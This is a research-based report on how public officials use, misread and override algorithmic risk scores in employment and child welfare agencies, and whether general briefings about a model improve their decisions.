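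The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, written for EU institutions, is the most specific of these documents about what officials should learn. It includes compulsory training, before officials start, on what a system can and cannot do, and exercises based on known failures. For these exercises, the invented benefit agency could use some of the 800 claims that its model flagged because of innocent address changes. The organisation should also review its oversight arrangements whenever it updates the system, since a change in the model's logic can make earlier training obsolete. Other items cover working conditions, such as a maximum workload, a job description that expressly permits overrides, and occasional tests of how officials decide without the system.

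The checklist is a tool for self-assessment, so ticking every box does not show that an institution complies with the law. An institution can satisfy one item with plain-language summaries of either the system's logic or the reasoning behind each decision under review. An official who received only the reasoning could read hundreds of these summaries without learning how often the system's flags are wrong.

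## How do officials actually use risk scores?

Several studies have followed officials who work with risk scores but know little about the model that produces them. The most detailed evidence comes from Swiss employment offices and child welfare teams in Colorado. Officials in both places took notice of the scores but seldom used them as the agency had intended.

### A second opinion for Swiss caseworkers

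The canton of Fribourg tried out a profiling system in its public employment offices in 2013 and 2014. Earlier research had found that Swiss caseworkers expected jobseekers to find work much sooner than the jobseekers actually did. The canton wanted to correct this optimism with a second opinion, so that people at risk of long-term unemployment would get help early. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) analyse what happened to 3,183 jobseekers and the 86 caseworkers who advised them.

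At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence, wage expectations and applications. She also estimated how many days the person would be unemployed. The system combined her answers with administrative records and made its own estimate, using one of 12 models for groups defined by sex, age and language region. Each model had about 250 variables. The system then showed or withheld the prediction at random, so each caseworker saw predictions for only some of her clients. Differences between caseworkers therefore can't explain the results.

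Arni (2026), in *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, describes a screen that showed the caseworker the predicted number of days, a "barometer" that placed the jobseeker on a scale, and a sentence that rated the risk of long unemployment from low to high. The screen also showed the caseworker's own estimate. It did not show why the prediction was long or short, or how often such predictions came true.

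The table adds up Arni and Körtner's estimates. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, that showing the prediction made.

| Outcome | All jobseekers | Predicted 90 days or less | Predicted 91–180 days | Predicted over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second meeting within 30 days | +0.9 | +5.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| Left for a job within 3 months | +1.5 | +6.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Left for a job within 12 months | +2.2 | +5.0 | +2.7 | −0.8 |
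| Sent on a programme within 90 days | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Sanctioned within 90 days | +0.5 | +0.2 | +2.3 | −1.5 |

The canton had hoped for more effort in the last column, but caseworkers instead arranged more early meetings with people whose predicted unemployment was short. This also went against official guidelines, under which caseworkers were to meet the most employable jobseekers at least every two months and those who faced some obstacles usually once or twice a month.

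The difference between short and medium predictions is fairly well supported for early meetings (7.0 points, with a standard error of 2.6) and for jobs within three months (7.4 points, with a standard error of 3.2). The estimates in the other rows are compatible with no effect. Jobseekers who found work sooner do not seem to have taken worse jobs, since they later earned about as much as the control group and returned to unemployment at a similar rate.

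Caseworkers also revised their beliefs, though the evidence is weaker. When asked again about three months later, they had shortened their estimates for people with short predictions by about 24 days more than the control group, who saw no predictions. But only 37% of cases have both estimates, and the control group also revised their estimates because by then they knew the jobseekers better.

### A prediction that was nearly worthless

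The predictions were very poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, while caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. When one jobseeker's prediction was 100 days longer than another's, the first was unemployed for only about four days longer on average. When a caseworker's estimate was 100 days longer, the average difference was 33 days.

This changes the meaning of the main result. Arni and Körtner write that caseworkers shifted effort towards people who already had good prospects. But in the control group, people with short predicted unemployment left for a job within three months at almost the same rate as people with medium predictions. So caseworkers mostly gave extra attention to people whom an inaccurate model had labelled as likely to find work easily. The attention probably helped these jobseekers find work faster, so the same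 meetings might have helped other people too.

In the official evaluation, *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung*, Arni and Schiprowski (2015) trace much of the inaccuracy to haste. When the researchers built the models, they had followed the people in their sample for at most 141 days, and about 90% of the unemployment spells had not ended. They filled in the missing durations with those of similar people from earlier years. The models could therefore learn almost nothing about how the new information, such as motivation, related to long unemployment.

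Caseworkers rated 66% of the individual predictions as realistic, even though the predictions hardly correlated with the caseworkers' own estimates. A prediction of 120 days seems plausible for most jobseekers, so an official who judges predictions one at a time may never notice that they are nearly useless. She would need a table of past predictions and outcomes to see this.

The evaluation also reports that the prediction pointed in the right direction in about 60% of cases: it was longer than the caseworker's estimate when hers was too short, and shorter when hers was too long. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because caseworkers underestimated durations by about 82 days on average, so giving everyone the same fairly long prediction would also often have pointed in the right direction.

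### What the training covered

Before the trial, caseworkers attended information events with detailed slides on how to use the barometer, and they had a long and a short guide to filling it in. Many then failed to complete the questionnaire, so there was a repeat session in September 2013. Arni and Schiprowski describe this session as a reminder of how important it was to take part consistently, which suggests it was meant to secure caseworkers' cooperation rather than to teach them how the model worked. Completion rose to about 90%, so Arni and Körtner begin their sample in October.

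A general explanation at that point might not have helped anyway. Development tests using the filled-in durations had suggested that the model's predictions would point in the right direction in 69% to 90% of cases, depending on the group. A briefing with those figures would have made caseworkers trust the predictions too much. An agency can only explain what it knows about a model, so it should test the model on completed cases before telling officials how far to rely on it.

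Caseworkers also seem to have lacked clear instructions about what to do with a prediction. Arni and Schiprowski conclude that policymakers would first have to decide which jobseekers such a tool is meant to help and what should happen for each risk group. Without such guidance, a caseworker who sees "low risk" could reasonably conclude that a quick push would get the jobseeker into work.

### Were caseworkers avoiding blame?

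Arni and Körtner offer a different explanation, which depends on who else sees the prediction. Normally, a supervisor who notices that a jobseeker has been unemployed for a long time can't tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. If the prediction was 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 200, the supervisor has more reason to blame the caseworker. A prediction of long unemployment protects the caseworker, because the supervisor already expected the case to take time.

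In their model, the caseworker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which shortens the expected duration b to b(1 − e). The supervisor expects the case to end within a benchmark κp, where p is the prediction and κ is a number that says how strict the supervisor is. The caseworker's payoff is

payoff = −αb(1 − e) − (β/2)e² − γ × [1 if b(1 − e) > κp, otherwise 0]

The first term is the cost to her of long unemployment, the second is the cost of effort, and the third is the blame γ she gets for missing the benchmark. To avoid blame she needs an effort of at least

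e = 1 − κp / b

Suppose κ is 1 and an official expects a jobseeker to need 100 days. She has to shorten the spell by 20% if the prediction is 80 days, and by 40% if it is 60 days. If the prediction is 150 days, she is under no pressure to shorten it.

In a second version of the model, luck also affects how long the person is unemployed. Effort then matters most when the benchmark is demanding but within reach. If the official thinks the case will take a year whatever she does, a prediction of 60 days gives her little reason to try harder. Her response should therefore be strongest when she expects a short spell of unemployment and the algorithm also predicts one.

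The next table gives Arni and Körtner's estimates of the prediction's effect on early meetings, in percentage points, for each combination of the prediction and the caseworker's own first estimate.

| | Caseworker expected 90 days or less | Caseworker expected 91–180 days | Caseworker expected over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted 90 days or less** | +12.9 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| **Predicted 91–180 days** | +5.5 | −7.0 | −2.2 |
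| **Predicted over 180 days** | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The largest increase is where the model predicts it, but the rest of the table fits the model less well. Predictions of a short spell had no effect when the caseworker expected a medium spell but had some effect when she expected a long one, although these cells are small and the estimates imprecise. The 7-point fall in the middle cell is statistically clear, and fear of blame can't explain it, because blame only increases effort in the model. A full diary might explain it, because a caseworker who sees some people sooner has to see others later. The model doesn't include this limit on her time.

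Some independent evidence suggests that caseworkers worry about results. Swiss employment offices have a performance index in which rapid reintegration counts for half. In a 2013 survey, 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and another 57% had supervisors who discussed the results with them. However, the model assumes that supervisors looked at individual predictions, and this was not observed in the experiment.

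The main rival explanation is cream-skimming, in which officials concentrate on easy cases to get quick successes. Arni and Körtner argue against it on the grounds that caseworkers in the control group did not hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work soon. The argument is good but not decisive, because a caseworker may be unsure of her own estimate and act on it only when the computer's prediction matches it. That would also produce the large number in the top left cell. An experiment that hid the predictions from supervisors in some offices could separate the two explanations.

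The results also warrant some caution because Arni registered the trial only in June 2026, more than 12 years after it ended. Nobody can therefore check whether the researchers had planned to divide jobseekers by the number of days predicted. But the cutoffs of 90 and 180 days follow the colours on the barometer, and the pattern for meetings is similar without cutoffs.

### Child welfare teams talk about a score

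The Fribourg data show what caseworkers did but not what they thought, for which the best source is a set of recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided whether to assign each report for investigation or screen it out. The county randomly gave some teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20, which predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years.

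These caseworkers had received only a general explanation of the score. In a compulsory three-hour training session, they learned that it was based on historical data on child welfare reports and public benefits, not on the current report, and that they were not required to act on it. They did not learn how the model weighted its 460 possible predictors. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know what the scores meant.

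Teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the case and reached a view. If the score matched their view, they moved on, and no recorded team questioned a score that supported its decision. If the score was in the middle of the scale, they dismissed it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. Teams paid most attention to very high or very low scores. When one of these differed from their view, they usually explained why the score was wrong and kept their decision.

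Only two high scores changed a decision, and both changes led to more intervention. In one case, a score of 16 led a team to take unexplained cuts on a child more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who already had an open case on the family.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. The lack of association also suggests that caseworkers' judgments and the model's scores measured different things. If the two had independently identified the same families as at risk, families with high scores would have been investigated more often even if nobody had looked at the scores. However, the sample is too small to rule out odds of investigation about three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1.

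The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Its evidence is still unusually direct, because in most studies researchers have to infer officials' reasoning from their decisions or ask them about it afterwards.

### Were they right about the model?

Caseworkers defended their decisions with theories about how the score worked. Some of these theories can be checked against what Eiermann and colleagues report about the model.

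| What caseworkers said or assumed | Was it right? |
|---|---|
| The score ignores injuries and events described in the current report. | Yes. The training had told them so. |
| A long history with child welfare services produces a high score. | Probably. The model uses such records, but its weights are not in the study. |
| Parents' criminal records and drink-driving charges affect the score. | No. The model had no criminal justice data. |
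| The score is especially sensitive to alcohol abuse, sexual abuse and young children. | Unknown. Nobody had told them the weights. |
| The score misses facts such as a new step-parent or help the family already gets. | Largely yes, when these appear only in the report or in caseworkers' own knowledge. |
| A score in the middle of the scale is neutral. | Mostly no. Scores below 9 meant a chance of removal under 5%. |

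Caseworkers' mistaken belief that the score includes criminal records matters because they could see these records themselves. A team that thinks the score already includes a father's convictions may discount them to avoid counting them twice, even though the model does not use them. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only criminal history was a drink-driving charge, which was not in the model's data.

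Caseworkers also misread the scale. One team that was unsure about a complex case saw a score of 8 and took it to mean that the prediction was uncertain too. But an 8 meant that the risk was low, with fewer than one in 20 such children expected to be removed from home. Even at 20, the highest score, the chance of removal was 35%, so most of these children would stay at home. Caseworkers were right that neighbouring scores in the middle of the scale differ little in risk, and a low chance of removal doesn't prove that a report needs no investigation. But they discussed only the score, although the percentages were on the screen next to it.

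Caseworkers understood the model's most important limitation and used it sensibly, but they also blamed disagreements with the model on features it didn't have. Apart from the two teams that acted on a high score, they rarely seem to have asked whether their own judgement was wrong. Overemphasis on history is a convenient objection because it can explain away any unwelcome score. Caseworkers can say that a high score reflects old problems, or that a low one means the family has no records yet.

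### When scores do change decisions

Other child welfare agencies have seen larger effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 4,681 families, in which teams could consult a score from 1 to 20. Differences in harm between groups of children, such as by race or income, were about half as large when teams had the score.

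In Northampton County, officials did more for the children with the highest scores, while the Fribourg caseworkers did more for jobseekers who were predicted to be unemployed only briefly. Fear of blame could explain both. The worst outcome for a child welfare official is that she ignores a high score and a child is then hurt, while for an employment caseworker it may be that someone expected to find work quickly stays unemployed. One Colorado team worried that, because of the score, a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out a report. The blame explanation is only a conjecture, since the agencies also differed in their models and in who received the score.

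### Poland's rarely changed profiles

Polish job centres used a profiling system from 2014 to 2019. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, the system gave each demographic fact and interview answer about an unemployed person between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, which in turn determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers, such as 22 possible main obstacles to finding work. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, where the chances of getting help were lowest.

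Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They left the rest unchanged despite widespread dissatisfaction with the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

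Automation bias in the usual sense doesn't explain why an official who thinks a system is useless almost never overrides it, because she doesn't believe the output. A more likely reason is that an override takes time and, unlike accepting the profile, may have to be defended. Counsellors could also steer the total without recording an override, by choosing which of the fixed answers best matched what the person had said. The rate of 0.58% therefore measures only formal disagreement, and counsellors may have exercised more discretion than it suggests.

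*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the Polish ministry advised counsellors to hide the interview questionnaire and its standard answers from unemployed people, to prevent abuse. This made it harder for the unemployed to notice when a counsellor had chosen the wrong answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, add that restricted access to such algorithms often makes it unclear whether they were built correctly or from reliable data.

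### Do civil servants trust algorithms too much?

Besides automation bias, researchers have used experiments to study selective adherence, in which officials follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, including stereotypes about a group.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands, using invented personnel decisions. In their first study, the 605 participants were no more willing to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The second study, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also found that people followed advice more often when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect.

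The result for civil servants is reassuring but hard to generalise. The researchers ran that study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm had harmed many families. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The test for automation bias showed only that participants trusted an algorithm no more than an expert, and they could have trusted both too much. The study also used a single invented case, which can't reproduce the pressure of working through many files in a day.

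Selective adherence need not involve stereotypes. In a later experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that officers were more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when it matched their own professional judgement. The Colorado teams behaved the same way. This can be reasonable, because a competent official has good reason to doubt advice that conflicts with strong evidence, but it is a mistake when she checks only the advice she dislikes.

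A technical fault in Allegheny County created a natural experiment on real decisions, because screeners sometimes saw miscalculated risk scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that screeners were more likely to send a referral for investigation when the miscalculated score was too low than when it was too high. If they had simply followed the scores, they would have done the opposite. They evidently used other information about the family, which partly made up for the fault. Senior screeners also sent more referrals for investigation than junior or temporary staff who saw the same score in the same kind of case.

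Screeners in the same county also reduced the difference between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%. Selective adherence to racial stereotypes would predict the opposite, though this result doesn't rule out such bias elsewhere.

### What could better understanding change?

The Colorado teams made factual mistakes about the model despite three hours of training and a screen that displayed the percentages. They did not understand that the score contains no criminal records or that an 8 means a risk of removal below 5%. Such mistakes should be the easiest problem to fix, because these facts take only a few minutes to learn, but a briefing would probably have to include practice on real scores. It might also help if the screen showed the percentage instead of the 1-to-20 scale.

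Understanding the model might also make officials less likely to question only unwelcome scores, but less reliably, because an official who knows more about a model's weaknesses also has more reasons to dismiss it. Before showing teams a score, the agency could ask them to name what it leaves out, so that they can't tailor their objections to the result. It could also show them how often they and the score had each been right in past disagreements.

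Officials also need to know how to combine a score with other evidence, which an account of the model's weights does not explain. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on child welfare risk assessments in which workers had no guidance on combining the score with clinical judgement, so each organisation had to work it out for itself. Some workers in the stricter of the states studied manipulated the assessment. More training on the instrument would be unlikely to stop them, because they already know it well enough to get the result they want.

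The low override rate in Poland seems to have had little to do with how well counsellors understood the profiling system. Counsellors who already thought profiling was useless would not have overridden it more often if someone had explained how the points worked. They needed time, and confidence that a supervisor would not hold an override against them. A lack of understanding may also not explain why Senegalese tax inspectors left many of the algorithm's cases unopened, since its formula was simple.

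Whether a better explanation would have helped in Fribourg depends on why caseworkers favoured people predicted to be unemployed for a short time. If they had misunderstood the tool's purpose, a clear statement of whom it was meant to help could have changed their behaviour. If they feared blame, telling them more about the model would have made little difference, and a more accurate model could have made matters worse by giving supervisors better grounds for treating its predictions as targets. In that case, supervisors most need the explanation. A supervisor who knows that the predictions explain less than 1% of the variation in unemployment has no good reason to blame a caseworker when a prediction proves wrong.

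## Does a general explanation given beforehand improve decisions?

The Colorado teams were wrong about simple facts, such as whether the score included criminal records. A briefing could correct such mistakes, but officials who know more about a model do not automatically make better decisions. Several steps must succeed between learning about the model and making a better decision, and researchers can test each step separately.

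### Four links from a briefing to a decision

The claim that a general explanation improves decisions depends on four steps. The official has to understand the explanation, predict where the model will fail, rely on the model accordingly, and decide better as a result. The table applies these steps to the invented benefit agency, after a briefing on how its model uses address changes.

| Link | What the official does | How to test it |
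|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knows that a recent move raises the score | Ask her which facts raise a score |
| Prediction | Expects most flags on people with innocent moves to be mistaken | Show her flagged claims and ask which flags are wrong |
| Reliance | Dismisses those flags and checks the others | Record her view before and after she sees the flag |
| Decision | Finds more wrong claims with the same number of checks | Compare her results with those of officials who had no briefing |

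Evidence that people understood an explanation is only weak evidence that it improved their decisions. An official may understand the explanation and still be unable to tell which flags are wrong. She may doubt a flag but check the claim anyway, because a missed error would count against her. She may also depart from the model in the right cases and then make mistakes of her own.

Reliance is hard to measure because an official who agrees with the model may have reached the same view herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares people's decisions before and after they see the advice, and infers reliance only where the first decision and the advice differ. Suppose an official judges 100 claims, then sees the model's answers and disagrees with 30 of them. The model is right about 20 of these and she is right about 10. She switches to the model's answer in 15 of the 20 and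 keeps her own in 4 of the 10, so she ends up right about 19 of the 30.

If a briefing raises the 4 to 8 and changes nothing else, she gets four more claims right. But if it merely makes her more suspicious of the model, the 4 may rise to 8 while the 15 falls to 10, and she gets one fewer right. A manager who counted only how many of the model's mistakes officials caught would see the same improvement in both cases.

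### Teaching people where a model fails

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction link directly in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to answer each one. Participants did not have to know the answers. The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old. Participants then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

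After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations. But there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, but some gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. A busy official may therefore not learn as much from the same material.

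The descriptions came from an earlier study by Mozannar and co-authors (2023), which tested whether they improve decisions. It used onboarding, which is training that people receive before they start to work with a model. An algorithm found groups of cases in which people and the model performed differently, and a language model wrote a short rule for each group. Stringham and colleagues report that people then classified images more accurately with the help of an image-recognition model. People who answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo did not improve. Stringham and colleagues used the same exam questions and rules, and found that people predicted the model's failures better. It seems that people can learn where a model fails without making better decisions.

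One reason is that a person who knows that the model is bad at a subject may be no better at it herself. If she follows the model everywhere except in one group of cases, which she decides on her own, the change in overall accuracy is

gain = g × (q − p)

where g is the group's share of all cases, p is the model's accuracy in the group and q is hers. Suppose the group makes up a sixth of all cases, the model is right in 20% of them and she would be right in 70%. Her overall accuracy rises by about 8 percentage points. If she would also be right in only 20%, she gains nothing, however well she has learned the rule.

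The rules may also have been poor. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could recover already known failure patterns. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), the 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25. Giving a language model the list of errors and asking what they had in common often did better, with several averages near or above 4. An agency that generates such rules automatically should have someone check them against real cases before teaching them to anyone.

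### Which failures are worth teaching?

Officials can remember only a few rules, so an agency has to choose. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for a group of cases:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = the model's errors in the group / its correct results in the group

They treat a group as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. This threshold would not work for the benefit agency. If we count a flag on a correct claim as an error, 3,000 of the agency's 4,000 flags are errors, so the error ratio for all flags together is already 3.

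| Group of flagged claims | Errors | Correct flags | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent address change caused the flag | 760 | 40 | 25% | 19 |
| Innocent address change, but income records caused the flag | 280 | 120 | 9% | 2.3 |
| All flags | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 3 |

Both groups pass the 0.5 threshold, but a warning about the second group would do harm because its flags are more reliable than average. When risk scores have low precision, an agency should compare the reliability of each group's flags with that of all flags.

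Better models also have fewer error patterns that can be taught. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five topics that passed their threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, and these covered 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found only one, which covered 11%, so even someone who learned to recognise that topic perfectly would have no warning of the other 89%. (They left out one topic on which accuracy was zero.)

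### Warnings attached to groups of cases

An earlier experiment came closer to measuring decisions. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 crowd workers in the United States and gave each 30 items to label. They judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, named the type of landscape in satellite images, or identified birds. In each task, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw a model's answers, and a third saw the answers along with what the researchers call behaviour descriptions.

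The model was a mock-up, so the researchers could set its accuracy. It was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of one group of five difficult items, and 20% of another group of five. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate, but its accuracy on these 30 items was 73%. In the third condition, a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" appeared next to each difficult item.

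| Task | Difficult items | Model with descriptions, compared with no model | Compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points more accurate (6 to 22) | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points more accurate (0 to 16) | No significant difference overall; better on woodpeckers |

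The last column matters most to an agency that already has a model, because it isolates the effect of the explanation. The two significant overall improvements are relative to people who had no model. The experiment did not establish a benefit from the explanation itself, although with about 25 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The descriptions clearly helped with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the model's answers accepted its mistakes and did worse than people without a model. Those who also saw the descriptions avoided this, since they could tell the two species apart once they had a reason to look. The descriptions could add little with the satellite images, because people got about 90% right on their own and corrected the model without prompting.

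The hotel reviews are the most worrying case. People working alone were right only 56% of the time, but they could have used the warnings without any skill at judging reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the model is right on 20% of a group, the opposite answer is right on the other 80%. Someone who accepted the model's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them on difficult ones would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. Participants had exact figures on where the model failed but did not work out how to use them, and on average they did worse than the model's 73%.

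An agency should therefore explain what a figure means for the decision. Telling officials that precision is 25% is less useful than telling them that three out of four flagged claims have nothing wrong with them and that a flag is only a reason to check.

These warnings were also easier to use than a briefing would be. They appeared next to the items they concerned, so people did not have to remember a rule or recognise when it applied. Cabrera and colleagues mention that an organisation could instead show such descriptions only during training or the first few uses, but they did not test this.

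### Tutorials and lessons in machine learning

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) counts tutorials as general explanations if they use selected training examples to give people an idea of the whole model before they start. Lai, Liu and Tan designed such tutorials in 2020 for the hotel reviews task.

Such a tutorial could teach people what fake reviews look like, which would help even without the model, or it could teach them when the model goes wrong. An agency would value both, but only the second would show that officials had learned to interpret the score. An experiment can distinguish the two effects by testing people with and without the model after the tutorial.

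Officials could apply a lesson on machine learning in general to every system the agency buys, but they would not learn anything about address changes from it. There is some indirect evidence that this matters. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, participants with graduate training in computer science still improved by 11 percentage points when they learned the particular model's weaknesses. The others improved by 20 points, perhaps because they knew less about such models beforehand. Specific teaching apparently still helped people who had far more general knowledge than a short course could provide.

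### What child welfare screeners asked for

The best evidence on what officials want comes from a county in Colorado. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen child welfare reports. The study involved the same kind of score that the Douglas County teams used.

Three teams first reviewed seven to nine past cases each. They saw the score along with the information screeners usually get, such as the ages of the people involved and a written description of the possible abuse. They tended to ignore the score when it conflicted with their own judgment, and they worried that it could discourage critical thinking. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. In later interviews, screeners wanted to know why the model made its predictions, how much each factor counted and what steps the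 model took. They also wanted to know what changes could reduce a child's risk, but the model had learned only correlations, so it could not be used to identify such changes.

Several of these requests are for general explanations. A team that does not know what a score means needs to learn this once, before it sees any cases.

The researchers designed five screens. They dropped one that showed similar past cases, because screeners said that basing a decision on an earlier family can lead to bias. In the final test, 13 screeners used the other four to complete 73 case analyses. The cases combined real referral narratives, from which the county had removed the names, with artificial data on each family. After each case, the screeners ticked the explanations they had found helpful.

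| What the screen showed | Type | Helpful in |
|---|---|---|
| The factors that raised or lowered this child's score | Case explanation | 67 of 73 |
| How often children with a given score were removed from home, and what their records looked like | General explanation | 15 of 73 |
| How the score would change if a fact were different | Case explanation | 12 of 73 |
| All factors ranked by their overall importance | General explanation | 0 of 73 |

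The test behind this poor result put general explanations at a disadvantage. Screeners saw all the screens while they were deciding, and the case details opened by default. A ranking of factors is the same for every child, so seeing it again with each new case can hardly help. When they first saw the designs, screeners said that both general screens held too much information to use during a decision but could be useful in training. Zytek and colleagues also suggest that screeners might get more from them before screening, but did not test this.

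The figures also measure opinions. The data were artificial and had no real outcomes, so the researchers could not check whether any screen led to better decisions. Screeners who explained why they trusted a score most often said that it agreed with their intuition. Some may have found the case details helpful because the details confirmed what they already thought.

### Fifty readers of a decision tree

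Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) compared general and case explanations more directly in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, though only on the first link. They recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49, four-fifths of whom were 30 or younger. Each person read about five patients whom a decision tree had classified as being at high or low risk of heart disease.

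A case explanation gave the one rule that applied to the patient. A general explanation listed all the rules that lead to high risk and then identified the one the patient met. Before and after reading the explanation, participants ticked the features they thought the model used. They also rated, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), whether they now understood how the model would behave for another patient.

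| Explanation | Rated understanding | Features wrongly ticked or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Case, smaller tree | 0.71 | 7% |
| Case, larger tree | 0.67 | 13% |
| General, smaller tree | 0.72 | 19% |
| General, larger tree | 0.74 | 30% |

The ratings barely differ, but the error rate is more than four times as high in the last row as in the first. People understood the longer explanations less well than the shorter ones, but felt they understood both equally well.

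However, the test was harder with a general explanation. Participants then had to tick every feature in the tree, whereas with a case explanation they had to tick only the few in the patient's own rule. Someone who ticked only the features that had decided the patient's risk would have been right with a case explanation but wrong with a general one. The explanations also appeared with each patient rather than beforehand, and nobody had to predict a result or make a decision. We therefore cannot conclude that case explanations lead to better decisions.

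The wording caused some of the errors. A rule might classify a patient as high risk because of high cholesterol "even if" he is not a heavy smoker. With the larger trees, around half the participants or more took such a phrase to mean that smoking played no part, although the tree had used smoking in its decision. A briefing should avoid this phrasing.

Sivaprasad and colleagues found that 11 people preferred case explanations, 16 strongly preferred general ones, and 22 slightly preferred general ones. These preferences did not reliably match what people understood, so asking staff which format they like is a poor way for an agency to choose one.

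### Which features matter, or where the model errs?

The experiments mostly tested explanations of how the model uses its data, such as a ranking of factors or a list of rules, and explanations of where it makes mistakes, such as a group of cases in which most flags are wrong.

Explaining a model's errors has better support than describing its features. People who learned about the errors became better at predicting failures, and the woodpecker result shows that this knowledge can improve decisions when people have the skill to take over. No screener found the ranking of factors helpful, and readers of the decision trees misread long lists of rules. Cabrera and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which more detail about a model made people worse at noticing its mistakes, apparently because it overloaded them. However, these studies used different tasks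 and people, and none compared the two kinds of content directly.

A briefing still needs to include some features, because officials use them to recognise an unreliable flag. It makes sense to start from the model's errors and explain the features that help officials spot them. A complete ranking of the features can go in an appendix.

For this approach, the agency needs the results of enough checked cases to know where its flags fail, which the canton of Fribourg did not have when it introduced its predictions. The errors must also follow a pattern that people can describe. Cabrera and colleagues cite Bansal and co-authors, who found that people worked best with systems whose errors were simple and predictable. An agency with two equally accurate models could reasonably choose the one whose mistakes are easier to explain.

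### Do people forget what they learned?

A briefing can help only if officials remember it when they see a score. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) examined how well people could use a general explanation of the Austrian jobseeker model. Thirty people followed a fictional jobseeker through a flowchart, from her registration to the group the model placed her in. Ten read the explanation as text, ten talked it through with a researcher, and ten clicked through an interactive version.

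Participants then estimated the job chances of other fictional jobseekers. They also explained how the model would treat a woman with care duties and why it rated a similar man without care duties more highly. They could not look back at the explanation while doing this. People in every group forgot parts of it, and those with less education forgot more. The written version caused the most difficulty. A car mechanic who had read it said he had half understood it but could not explain it.

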